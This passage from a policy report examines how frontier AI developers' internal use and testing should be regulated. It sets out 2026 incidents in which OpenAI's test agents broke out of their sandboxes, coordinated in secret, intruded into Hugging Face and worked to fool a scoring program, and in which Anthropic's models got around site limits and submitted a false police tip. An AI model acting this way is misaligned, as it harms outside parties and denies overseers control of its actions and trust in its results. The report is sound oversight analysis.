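That shows that an outsider with access can find faults in the monitoring that the company has missed, but not whether any model would have exploited them. The argument for oversight holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, because the person best placed to notice an early sign of it usually works for the company that would have to report it.

### Reasons for less concern

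A company knows who its staff are. It can log what they do, withdraw their access and dismiss them, none of which it can do with an anonymous customer. This makes deliberate misuse less likely and easier to trace, and justifies lighter safeguards for some internal work.

However, internal access may extend well beyond a few trusted employees. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting at Anthropic switched off filters meant to stop models from giving dangerous biological information. According to 吕, this affected about 50,000 outside contractors and 133 million exchanges. The same setting switched off the logs, so normal monitoring missed the fault for nearly a year. The company later found no evidence of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called it the most serious matter in the August report.

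The lapse was a failure of internal safeguards and is little evidence of whether unreleased models are more dangerous than released ones. But it weakens the assumption that a company always knows what is happening on its own systems.

Knowing who the users are also does little to control 30,000 agents that act without a person watching each step. Anthropic automatically screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August, the screening system made more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. That count doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through.

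Another reply is that developers have strong reason to protect themselves, because they would suffer first if a model sabotaged code or a thief stole the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues agree that finding dangerous internal uses is in a company's interest, since it can then fix them before they cause an accident or attract a regulator's attention.

Companies will probably fix many routine faults out of self-interest, because those faults annoy the engineers who depend on the model. Self-interest is a weaker motive when protective measures slow research and outsiders would bear much of the harm. Kwon and Casper point out that isolating powerful models from the internet and restricting access to them takes money and time, while the first company to automate research may gain a growing advantage.

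The strongest argument for allowing internal use is that it exposes faults before a model reaches the public. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by NDTV, Opus 4.6 aggressively tried to obtain authentication tokens (digital keys to restricted systems) during a pilot inside the company. In rare cases, it also sent unauthorised emails to complete a task. Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour also came to light during internal use.

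This is a good reason to put fewer requirements on a model's first use by staff than on its launch. But a pilot still needs logs, limited permissions and people who read the results. There is no need to keep it secret from regulators, and a company that already keeps good records could tell them about it with little extra work.

Some laws now require reports on internal use, so regulators learn something before release. The main uncertainty is what the reports will contain. Charnock and colleagues find that neither California's law nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies which facts about internal deployment a developer should disclose. A company could describe its procedures at length without saying how many agents it runs or what share of their changes a person checks.

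Developers have good reasons to keep some of these facts from the public. Details of monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that reads them, avoid detection. News that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to hurry. These reasons support reporting the facts confidentially more than they support omitting them.

Outsiders may soon see more because companies have agreed to it, though no law requires it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) reports that the heads of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could check a company's account against its logs, which Jurkovic and colleagues could not do in their review. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact that review, though it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and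 colleagues expect different terms for future work.

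## Tests that reach outside people and systems

Companies usually test a model on their own computers, where a failure harms only the company. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported tests that affected outside people and organisations, none of whom had agreed to take part.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents inside isolated virtual computers called "sandboxes". Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. It could download software packages only from a server that OpenAI ran, but that server was connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had also left off safeguards that its public models have, because it wanted to measure the tested models'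 full abilities.

The agents found previously unknown flaws in the package server and used it to reach the internet, starting on 8 July. They also turned it into a message board where they shared discoveries and divided up work. Many were stuck on questions that no OpenAI model had solved, and they looked for answers elsewhere. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of its servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of another cloud company. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never meant to release.

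OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents from reaching the internet. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage, the company took the package server offline on 5 July and rebuilt it. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

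Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's systems led its investigators to the agents. The two companies compared stolen credentials on 20 July and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. OpenAI had taken nine days from the start of the break-in, and about eight weeks from the first warning signs, to recognise that its own agents were responsible.

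OpenAI then asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part in the unauthorised communication. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked on every ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the program did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

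Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the two independent groups investigating the incident to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the week when OpenAI failed to connect the break-in with its own test. Outsiders therefore have independent evidence about the agents, but they depend largely on OpenAI for an account of its own response.

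OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not run its automated monitors on these evaluations, although they already read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents. It had in effect exempted one of its riskiest tests from its own precautions. A company can keep monitoring a model even if it has to switch off the model's refusals to measure its capabilities. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

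### Anthropic's models on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes milder cases. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or a digital key, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

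In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already sold to the public, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description near the scene. The model was working on the real web without isolation, so only its written instructions limited what it did there. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

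The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed the tip because it had gone to spam and never reached a detective. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic also notified the other agencies involved and briefed the White House.

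This harm was small, and Anthropic rated the October cases as much less severe than others it had reported earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. A partner company had built the evaluations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection live. Anthropic found one of these incidents, from January 2026, only in August. Its first search had missed the relevant records, so it then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

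The same problem arose in a test run by a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates frontier models. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its own report on 4 August and has since changed the practice.

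Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the tests somewhat less realistic, since a model may behave differently on a copy of a website. It also doesn't cover everyday internal use, where some of the October cases arose.

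### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He accuses the company of misleading the public with assurances of secure testing and constant monitoring, and alleges that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

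These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The two sides' accounts differ on at least one point. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, while OpenAI credits its own alert of 19 July. OpenAI's technical report suggests that both mattered, because the alert exposed the agents and information from Hugging Face then confirmed the link. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The Anthropic cases partly support that objection, but the fact that other laboratories share the problem is a weak defence for ignoring particular warnings.

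Bonta is relying on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI. Because nobody was hurt, SB 53's duty to report incidents would probably have applied only if the agents' behaviour counted as deceiving OpenAI, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

The suit seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the surrender of profits, and orders to stop the alleged practices. A court order could make future tests safer, and the prospect of a suit may make other developers more careful. But Bonta's office announced its investigation only in September, after the attack had become public. A supervisor entitled to incident reports in May and June could have asked questions before the agents reached Hugging Face, though it might still have made the wrong decision, as OpenAI's own responders did on 27 June.

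A suit is also a slow way to get information. The state sent a subpoena on 30 September and complains that OpenAI answered with blog posts, public material and redacted messages. In a supervised test, the company would have agreed beforehand what records to keep and who could see them. But a lawsuit does not depend on an official having foreseen the danger, and it can be brought against a company that never asked for permission.

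### Releases called "experimental" or "preview"

Developers also deliberately test models on the public by releasing them before they consider them finished. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". Subscribers and developers could use it at once, and people with free accounts within days. Google did not publish a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. In the meantime, it said that it considered the release experimental and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The model became generally available on 17 June, about two months after Google published the card.

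Google said it had tested the model for safety before the release, and it can be reasonable to try a product on real users before fixing its final form. But the label, which described Google's confidence in the product, did not limit who could use the model or what they could do with it, so any danger would have been much the same as after an ordinary launch. The public also had the model for those three weeks without the document meant to describe its risks.

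The release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was closer to a real trial. Anthropic described it as a limited research preview for certain customers and published the safety document on the day it announced the release. Restricting access kept the model's hacking abilities away from most people who might misuse them, but the chosen partners were using it for real security work.

What a company calls a release makes little legal difference under newer laws. SB 53 treats most third-party use as deployment, and the EU's AI Act covers products supplied free of charge. Neither set of duties applied in March 2025, but a release like Gemini's would now need a published transparency report in California from the first day.

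### Whether purpose, users or effects should decide

A law could define a test by what the developer wants to learn, who uses the model, or how other people are affected. The ExploitGym run was a test by the first definition because OpenAI wanted to measure a dangerous capability, and by the second because only a few staff had access to the main model. Under either definition, an attack on another company would have counted as internal research.

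Basing exemptions on purpose is still useful. It distinguishes a hospital trying out a program from one that already relies on it, and it protects researchers who need unusual freedom for a short time. However, the developer knows its own purpose best, and almost any release can produce research data. Google was learning from Gemini's users, but it also learns from people who use its finished products.

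A limit on the number of users is easier to check and works well for ordinary products, where the people at risk are mostly customers, but it works badly for agents because they can affect people who don't use them. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police were not using an OpenAI or Anthropic model in these tests, so such a limit would not have protected them.

A test's effects are closest to what the public cares about, but they become known only afterwards, and a developer needs to know beforehand which rules apply. A practical rule would therefore depend on what the system could reach if it misbehaved. That would have been easy to answer for Haiku 4.5, which was on the live web and could press "submit". It would have been harder for ExploitGym, because OpenAI believed the agents were isolated and would have told a regulator so. Asking about possible effects is therefore useful only if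 someone checks the answer, for example by attacking the isolation before the test begins.

### Supervised testing under the EU AI Act

Article 2(8) of the AI Act does not exempt real-world testing, which means testing on actual people or in a system's intended setting. The rules on this testing are the closest the Act comes to an effects test. A developer has two lawful ways to run a real-world test before the system is on the market, and public authorities supervise both.

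Articles 57 to 59 of the Act provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm and the national authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time. The plan can include trials in real conditions. Officials give guidance and can suspend the work if they find a significant risk that cannot be reduced. Afterwards the firm receives a report on its work, which it can use to show that the system complies with the Act. A firm that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines for breaching the Act in the sandbox, but remains liable for damage to others. Article 59 also lets firms reuse personal data collected for other purposes, under strict conditions and only for systems that serve an important public interest such as health.

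Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers tests outside a sandbox for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and policing. The firm must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products, and register the test in an EU database. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. This rule has the same weakness as the automatic waivers in the American SANDBOX Act, since a risky test could begin because the authority lacked the staff to reply in time.

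A test may last up to six months. The firm can extend the test once, for up to six more months, if it notifies the authority and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The firm must report serious incidents and then fix the problem or suspend the test. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the firm is liable for any damage the test causes.

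Article 61 requires informed consent. Participants must learn beforehand what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. Law enforcement tests can go ahead without consent when asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

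These protections are stronger than those most financial sandboxes offer, and they suit a test with known participants. They would have done little for Hugging Face, because ExploitGym was not one of the listed high-risk uses and OpenAI did not intend to test in the real world. A plan agreed in advance covers the contact with outsiders that a developer expects. When a model escapes its test environment, the people affected have not consented, and officials depend on incident reports to find out.

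The Act originally required every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox working by 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The main high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027, so a firm whose country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day would have only four months to use it before then.

The Commission's original November 2025 proposal for these amendments also included a sandbox, run by the AI Office, for systems built on a company's own general-purpose model. A frontier developer could use such a sandbox to test a product under supervision. But participation would be voluntary, so a company could keep its most sensitive internal work out of it.

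### Silent trials in hospitals and live trials in Utah

Medical researchers can test software on live data with very little effect on anyone by running a silent trial, in which the software analyses current patients while their doctors treat them without seeing the results. *The Silent Trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto, which tested a model that predicted from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. The model's score fell from 0.90 during development to 0.50 in the silent trial, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

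The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and that the image format had changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of patients. A laboratory test on old records would probably have missed the fault, and a live trial would have exposed infants to useless predictions.

A silent trial is hard to classify by its setting alone. It looks like real-world testing because it runs in a working hospital on real patients' data, but nobody acts on the output. Strict rules on patient data make sense for it, but a right to have the system's decision reversed would serve no purpose. In Europe, much medical software would fall under the separate law on medical devices, although the AI Act's high-risk list includes emergency triage.

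Developers could test web agents in a similar way, by letting a model fill in a form but blocking the final click. Anthropic would still have learned that Haiku 4.5 would invent a witness statement, but the police would have received nothing. But researchers cannot use this method to learn how people respond to a system. For example, they can find out whether doctors trust wrong predictions or ignore correct ones only by showing doctors the results.

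Utah supervises trials at that later stage. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company for up to 12 months, with one extension of the same length, in return for safeguards and reports. In January 2026 the state announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before they go to a pharmacy. After that, the software can work with less direct supervision.

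This sequence gives the state evidence before it accepts more risk, but 250 cases are too few to detect rare errors reliably. Even if doctors found no serious mistakes, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a drug that thousands of people take, that rate would affect dozens of patients, so later checks matter at least as much as the first 250.

Utah negotiates the terms of each trial, whereas the EU sets most conditions in advance. Negotiation lets officials fit the safeguards to the product, as with the exclusion of painkillers, but it leaves patients less certain how the next trial will protect them. In both systems, the company must be able to describe the task and the people it will affect before the test begins. A company can do this for a program that renews prescriptions, but it is much harder for an evaluation like ExploitGym, which OpenAI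 ran to find out what its models could do.

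## How far the evidence from finance applies to frontier AI

Supporters and critics of AI sandboxes both rely on evidence from finance because AI sandboxes have produced few results. In May 2026, only one of the EU's 27 member states had a working AI sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The evidence from finance supports some parts of the argument better than others.

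### Ringe's case for AI sandboxes

Wolf-Georg Ringe, a professor of law and finance at the University of Hamburg, argued for AI sandboxes on the Oxford Law Blogs (2023) as a third way between strict rules and a free market. Firms would reach the market sooner because they would be surer of their legal position. Regulators could adjust a sandbox quickly, whereas the AI Act, proposed in 2021, was in his view partly outdated before it became law. Controlled tests would reveal risks to consumers, and regulators and firms would learn from each other.

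Ringe accepts that a sandbox needs enough staff with the right expertise, and that this is expensive. He also wants an "experimentation clause" that lets the authority apply existing law flexibly, since firms would otherwise have little reason to take part. He thought the draft AI Act's sandbox was largely symbolic, because the draft allowed member states to create one but did not require it, and gave authorities no room to depart from the rules. The final Act requires member states to create a sandbox but still gives authorities little room to depart from the rules.

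The evidence from finance is stronger for Ringe's argument about helping firms than for his argument about safety. British firms raised more money after entering the FCA's sandbox, but no study has shown that their customers were safer as a result.

### Allen's case against them

Allen replies that regulators can learn about a technology by talking to firms and advising them, without waiving any rules. The FCA has since moved in this direction. PYMNTS's *The ‘Sandbox’ Bill Bets on Faster AI Innovation* describes the FCA's plan for a "Supercharged Sandbox" with the chip company Nvidia. The sandbox would offer computing power, data and regulatory support, but no relief from consumer protection or money-laundering rules.

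Allen also disputes that technology inevitably outruns the law. In Allen's view, regulators are making a choice when they wait for a product to mature before applying existing rules, and firms can innovate without perfect legal certainty. This argument is persuasive where existing law covers the danger, as fair lending law covered Upstart's software, but it is less helpful for the internal use of frontier models, where there may be no existing rule to apply.

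Allen also argues that generative AI, which produces text and other content, offers too little benefit to justify weaker protections. The evidence dates from 2024 and early 2025. A Goldman Sachs analyst saw few uses that would repay the technology's enormous cost, an OpenAI model miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", and specialised legal research tools often gave wrong answers. Allen doubts that more data and computing power would fix such faults.

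Arguments against AI sandboxes can no longer rest on the premise that the technology has little to offer. Claude models now write most of Anthropic's code, and unreleased models have found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

Allen's evidence about how sandboxes work doesn't depend on that premise. Even if every product were excellent, volunteers would be an unrepresentative sample and officials could grow too close to firms. More capable systems can also do more damage, so capability alone is a poor reason to relax protections. *AI Sandbox or Quicksand* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, objects that US bills to allow AI waivers in finance would reward firms for deploying risky systems. That would be a problem however useful the systems were, but it is a prediction about bills that have not passed.

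Allen also cites the legal scholars Cristie Ford and Quinn Ashkenazy, who argue that loosening rules makes most sense in a staid industry with little innovation. Frontier AI is close to the opposite, and Allen's point has become stronger as AI has improved.

### Who gets an exemption

Financial sandboxes have a good safety record, but regulators chose the firms that took part and then restricted them. An automatic research exemption would cover developers without anyone screening them, so the small number of scandals in finance understates the risk of such an exemption.

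On some other points, the evidence from finance overstates the risk. An automatic exemption largely avoids the problems of regulators picking winners and becoming attached to their choices, because the regulator doesn't select companies. Those problems would return if a supervised exemption replaced it.

Frontier developers are also far larger than the typical firm in a financial sandbox. A company that can train a frontier model can afford lawyers and a testing plan, so supervision would hold it back less than the financial evidence suggests.

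A regulator has less power over a large company than over a start-up. A start-up that needs a licence to survive has good reason to cooperate, and closing it affects few people. South Korea's regulator faced a political dispute when it moved to close a platform with about 500,000 users. A government would find it much harder to withdraw a model that a major company's engineers, and perhaps some government agencies, relied on. Regulators have controlled small tests in finance easily, so the evidence from those tests makes oversight of frontier AI look easier than it would be.

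### What could go wrong

Losses in a financial sandbox mostly fall on customers, who agreed to take part, and the regulator can cap those losses in advance. The FCA required refund guarantees, and Australia limited the number of customers and the total money at risk. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered the July break-in, and nobody had set aside money to compensate it.

Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. A company that doesn't expect to pay for this harm tends to spend too little on preventing it, and outsiders can't protect themselves by refusing the product. Finance has externalities too, as the 2008 crisis showed, but the FCA keeps the activities most likely to cause them, such as deposit taking, out of its sandbox. The financial record is too reassuring about harm to outsiders because regulators have hardly tested products that could cause it on a large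 scale.

The evidence from finance understates the risk of irreversible damage from frontier AI. If a money transfer fails, the firm can repay the customer. But the kind of exit plan used to wind down a savings app could not undo the theft of a model.

Most AI experiments carry no such danger. If a model writes bad code on an isolated server, an engineer can delete it and no customer loses any savings. For this kind of work, the financial evidence if anything overstates the risk, and copying the FCA's safeguards would add cost for little benefit.

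### What a regulator can know

The FCA approves a particular product for a particular test. This works for an insurance policy or a payment app, which stays much the same for six months. A frontier model may change several times in that period, so results from tests of stable products are too reassuring about frontier AI. The Upstart case is a better guide because Upstart needed to keep changing the software it sold.

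Sandboxes also tend to receive products late in their development. Ahern cites advice from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, that sandboxes work best for products at the last three of nine levels of technological readiness. Earlier work belongs in a laboratory or a dedicated test facility. Many of the risks of frontier research arise during this earlier work, but a financial-style sandbox would usually admit a model only after that work was finished.

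Financial regulators understand loans, fraud and insolvency, and have supervised companies that deal with all three, even if the technology is new to them. Ahern points out that an AI authority would need expertise in machine learning, product safety and fundamental rights. For a frontier model, it might also need specialists in cyberattacks and biology, and the developer would hold much of the knowledge about that model.

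Most financial regulators underestimated the cost of a sandbox even in their own field, and an AI regulator would probably find each case harder. But it would supervise far fewer companies if it dealt only with frontier developers, so the total cost need not be higher. The shortage of people who can challenge what a developer tells them is a more serious problem than the number of cases.

Responsibility may also be split between several authorities. Plato-Shinar and Godwin, in *Regulatory Cooperation in AI Sandboxes*, warn of "regulatory black holes", where a harm falls between the duties of different authorities. They recommend the approach of Britain's Digital Securities Sandbox, which the FCA and the Bank of England run together under a detailed agreement to share information, consult each other early and report important investigations. Both already supervise finance, whereas a cybersecurity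 agency, a health regulator and an AI office would have much less in common. Even a good agreement between them would not help if none had power over the internal use of AI models.

### Why a frontier developer would join

A financial firm often needs a licence before it can sell anything, and a sandbox can help it get one. The AI Act has no such general licence. Providers of high-risk systems show that they comply by following technical standards or passing a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements that many can do themselves. An AI sandbox therefore removes a smaller obstacle than a financial one does.

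The sandbox also offers less when the test is over. According to Ahern, a firm that follows the EU's official technical standards will benefit from a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the requirements those standards cover, but a firm that completes a sandbox test gets only a report, which assessors must take into account. Ahern adds that the ordinary rules mostly still apply during the test, and that firms may worry about showing trade secrets to officials who also deal with their competitors. Officials could also find a fault and suspend the work.

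Ahern reports anecdotal evidence that large firms may prefer to rely on their own lawyers and testing rather than join a regulatory sandbox. Start-ups have more to gain, since access is free for them and expert advice is expensive. Spain's pilot sandbox received 44 applications and chose 12 projects, including a credit-rating tool, a system for screening job candidates and one for monitoring patients by telephone. These projects are useful tests for the AI Act's high-risk rules, but they are very different from a frontier developer's unreleased model.

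A frontier developer that believes its internal work is exempt has even less reason to apply to a voluntary scheme. It would gain protection from fines it doesn't expect to face, and it would have to let an outside body learn what it was building. A voluntary scheme would therefore reach fewer developers than the hundreds of applications to the FCA suggest.

Voluntary entry also limits the economic case for sandboxes. A developer knows more about its system than buyers or officials do, and may be tempted to release it before testing it properly. A sandbox can narrow that gap by making the firm share its data and test results, but a company that wants to hide them can choose not to join.

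### Which lessons carry over

Temporary exemptions can last much longer than planned. Canadian crypto platforms stayed on individual waivers for years, partly because customers and staff had come to depend on the platforms. This lesson applies to frontier AI, even though the product is different, because a company can come to depend on a research model in the same way.

The risk that people will mistake participation for approval also applies to frontier AI, at least in supervised schemes. Payactiv used the words "CFPB-approved" to describe a narrow legal decision. A developer could just as easily advertise that a government had tested its model when officials had examined only one version for a few dangers. The public would find that claim harder to check than one about fees.

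Another finding applies to only part of AI. In Singapore, most firms interested in the sandbox needed advice on the rules, not a live test. An AI start-up may likewise need advice on whether its recruitment tool counts as high-risk. But when a frontier developer doesn't know what its own model can do, someone has to test the model, because legal advice can't answer that question.

Funding gains are not a useful measure of success for frontier AI sandboxes. Supporters of AI sandboxes still cite the British result, as The Regulatory Review notes, but it concerned small firms that struggled to attract investors. The average gain was about $700,000 over two years. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a single round in 2024, more than 9,000 times as much, according to a news report that Allen quotes. Even if a sandbox helped a frontier developer raise money, that would not be evidence of effective oversight.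 Better measures would be the number of serious faults found in testing, whether the developer fixed them, and whether the regulator changed a rule because of what it learned.

### Whether finance is relevant to automatic exemptions

A sceptic could object that automatic research exemptions are so unlike sandboxes that evidence about one reveals nothing about the other.

The objection is right that no financial study can show how often AI developers take undue risks under a research exemption. Even Switzerland's deposit allowance, the closest match in finance, produces almost no public data. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence of how such tests go wrong, although they reveal only what those companies found and disclosed.

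The objection is weaker when applied to the causes of the problems in financial sandboxes. An automatic exemption avoids the problems that came from supervision itself, such as officials favouring firms they had chosen. But others came from pressures that exist with or without a supervisor. Upstart wanted to change its software without waiting for a review, and the Canadian platforms had businesses that would have suffered if their relief had ended. AI developers face similar pressures. In finance, each of these episodes left a public record because a regulator had to make a decision. Under an automatic exemption, a company can change its model or keep using it for years without a decision by anyone outside the company, so the same problem would be harder to see.

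Finance is also relevant because supervised testing is the main alternative to an automatic exemption. The SANDBOX Act in the United States and the European Commission's proposal for a sandbox run by the AI Office would both introduce supervised testing for AI. Lawmakers comparing the two approaches need to know what supervision costs and where it has failed, and most of the evidence on these questions comes from finance.

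## How an exemption can be written to keep oversight

American drug law takes a middle course between a regulatory sandbox and an automatic exemption. A company may not sell a new drug without approval, but it needs results from patients to win approval. The law therefore exempts experimental drugs from the approval requirement once the company has told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) what it plans to do. An exemption for frontier AI research could borrow several of the drug exemption's conditions, though not all of them fit.

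### The exemption for experimental drugs

The case for advance notice became clear with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market. But while the application was pending, the company Richardson-Merrell gave doctors more than 2.5 million tablets, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The doctors gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 of those later reported babies with deformities. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported that 1,231 doctors had received the drug "for investigational use only". Earlier estimates had been about 100.

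The ban on sales had worked, but the harm came through the research exemption, and Congress tightened the law in 1962. The current rules are in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the online text of the federal regulations. A company must file its plan and safety data, then wait 30 days before giving the drug to anyone. The trial can then begin unless the FDA objects. The first trials usually involve 20 to 80 people, and the last ones up to several thousand. Tests on laboratory animals don't require this filing.

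The FDA lets a drug trial start if officials don't object by a deadline, which resembles the weakness in the American SANDBOX Act. But the FDA can also suspend a trial that has already begun, by telephone if necessary, so officials who miss the deadline can still stop it. The agency uses this power, called a clinical hold, fairly often, at least for plant-based drugs. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers 739 applications to test such drugs, about a quarter of which ended in an initial hold or withdrawal. The share may be lower for conventional drugs.

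The law can safely exempt animal tests of a drug because the drug becomes dangerous to people when someone takes it. But an AI model can cause harm outside the laboratory while it is still being tested, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a laboratory test. An AI exemption therefore needs conditions that apply before a model has any outside users.

### Notice and early limits

A developer would first tell the regulator that it has trained a model above a set threshold, who is responsible for the model, and what it appears able to do in early tests. Without this notice, officials may have the power to inspect a model but not know it exists. A short notice takes little work, though a company that trains many exploratory versions would file often. A developer could avoid the duty by continuing to call the training unfinished, so the duty should begin when the main training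 run ends or when anyone outside the training team uses the model, whichever comes first.

The developer should be able to start its own first tests at once, within fixed limits, because those tests show whether the model is dangerous. A cap on users is easy to check, but 20 people can direct thousands of agents. Kwon and Casper mention, but do not recommend, a cap on the total computing power a company uses to run the model. This is harder to evade, and it also limits how much the company can use a valuable model before stronger security rules apply.

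A cap on computing power may be a poor measure of danger, as Kwon and Casper accept. A thorough set of safety tests could reach the cap, while one agent with the right passwords could do serious damage with very little computing power. A company could also stay under the cap by dividing its use among slightly different copies of a model, unless the law counted them together.

### Duties that follow what a model does

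Kwon and Casper also offer the option of basing duties on a model's function, whatever the company calls the work. Duties would begin when the company relies on the model for important tasks, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with weaker safeguards. This would cover research models that gradually become everyday tools. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that California will have to respond to the possibility of AI that fully automates AI research. A functional rule could name that use directly.

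The company would have to keep records of what each model can access, and officials would have trouble checking them. The company could also arrange the work to avoid triggering the duties. For example, a model might only "suggest" changes to the company's code while a separate program applies every suggestion automatically. A law could guard against this by making the duties begin when a model either reaches the computing cap or gains one of the listed permissions.

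A model will keep changing after that, so the developer also needs to know which changes to report. Drug companies must file with the FDA before they raise a dose, significantly increase the number of subjects or drop a safety test. They can act at once to remove an immediate danger and tell the FDA afterwards. An AI developer could file before it connects a model to new systems, opens it to many more staff or removes a safeguard, but could repair a fault without waiting.

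A law could also require a review when a model shows certain capabilities, such as sophisticated deception or advanced skill in biology, or when incidents form a pattern. Kwon and Casper, who describe this option, warn that companies might train models to pass the tests. A company might also split a large change into small ones to avoid a review. Logging every modification would make this easier to spot, but someone has to pay for the logs and for people who can interpret them.

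### Reporting incidents before anyone is hurt

The sponsor of a drug trial must tell the FDA within 15 days about any serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, or within seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening. The sponsor must also report any laboratory finding that suggests a significant risk to people, even if nobody has been hurt. California's SB 53 requires little early warning of this kind. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm.

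A broader reporting duty would bring in more reports, and officials could miss a serious one among many trivial ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the sorting of incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

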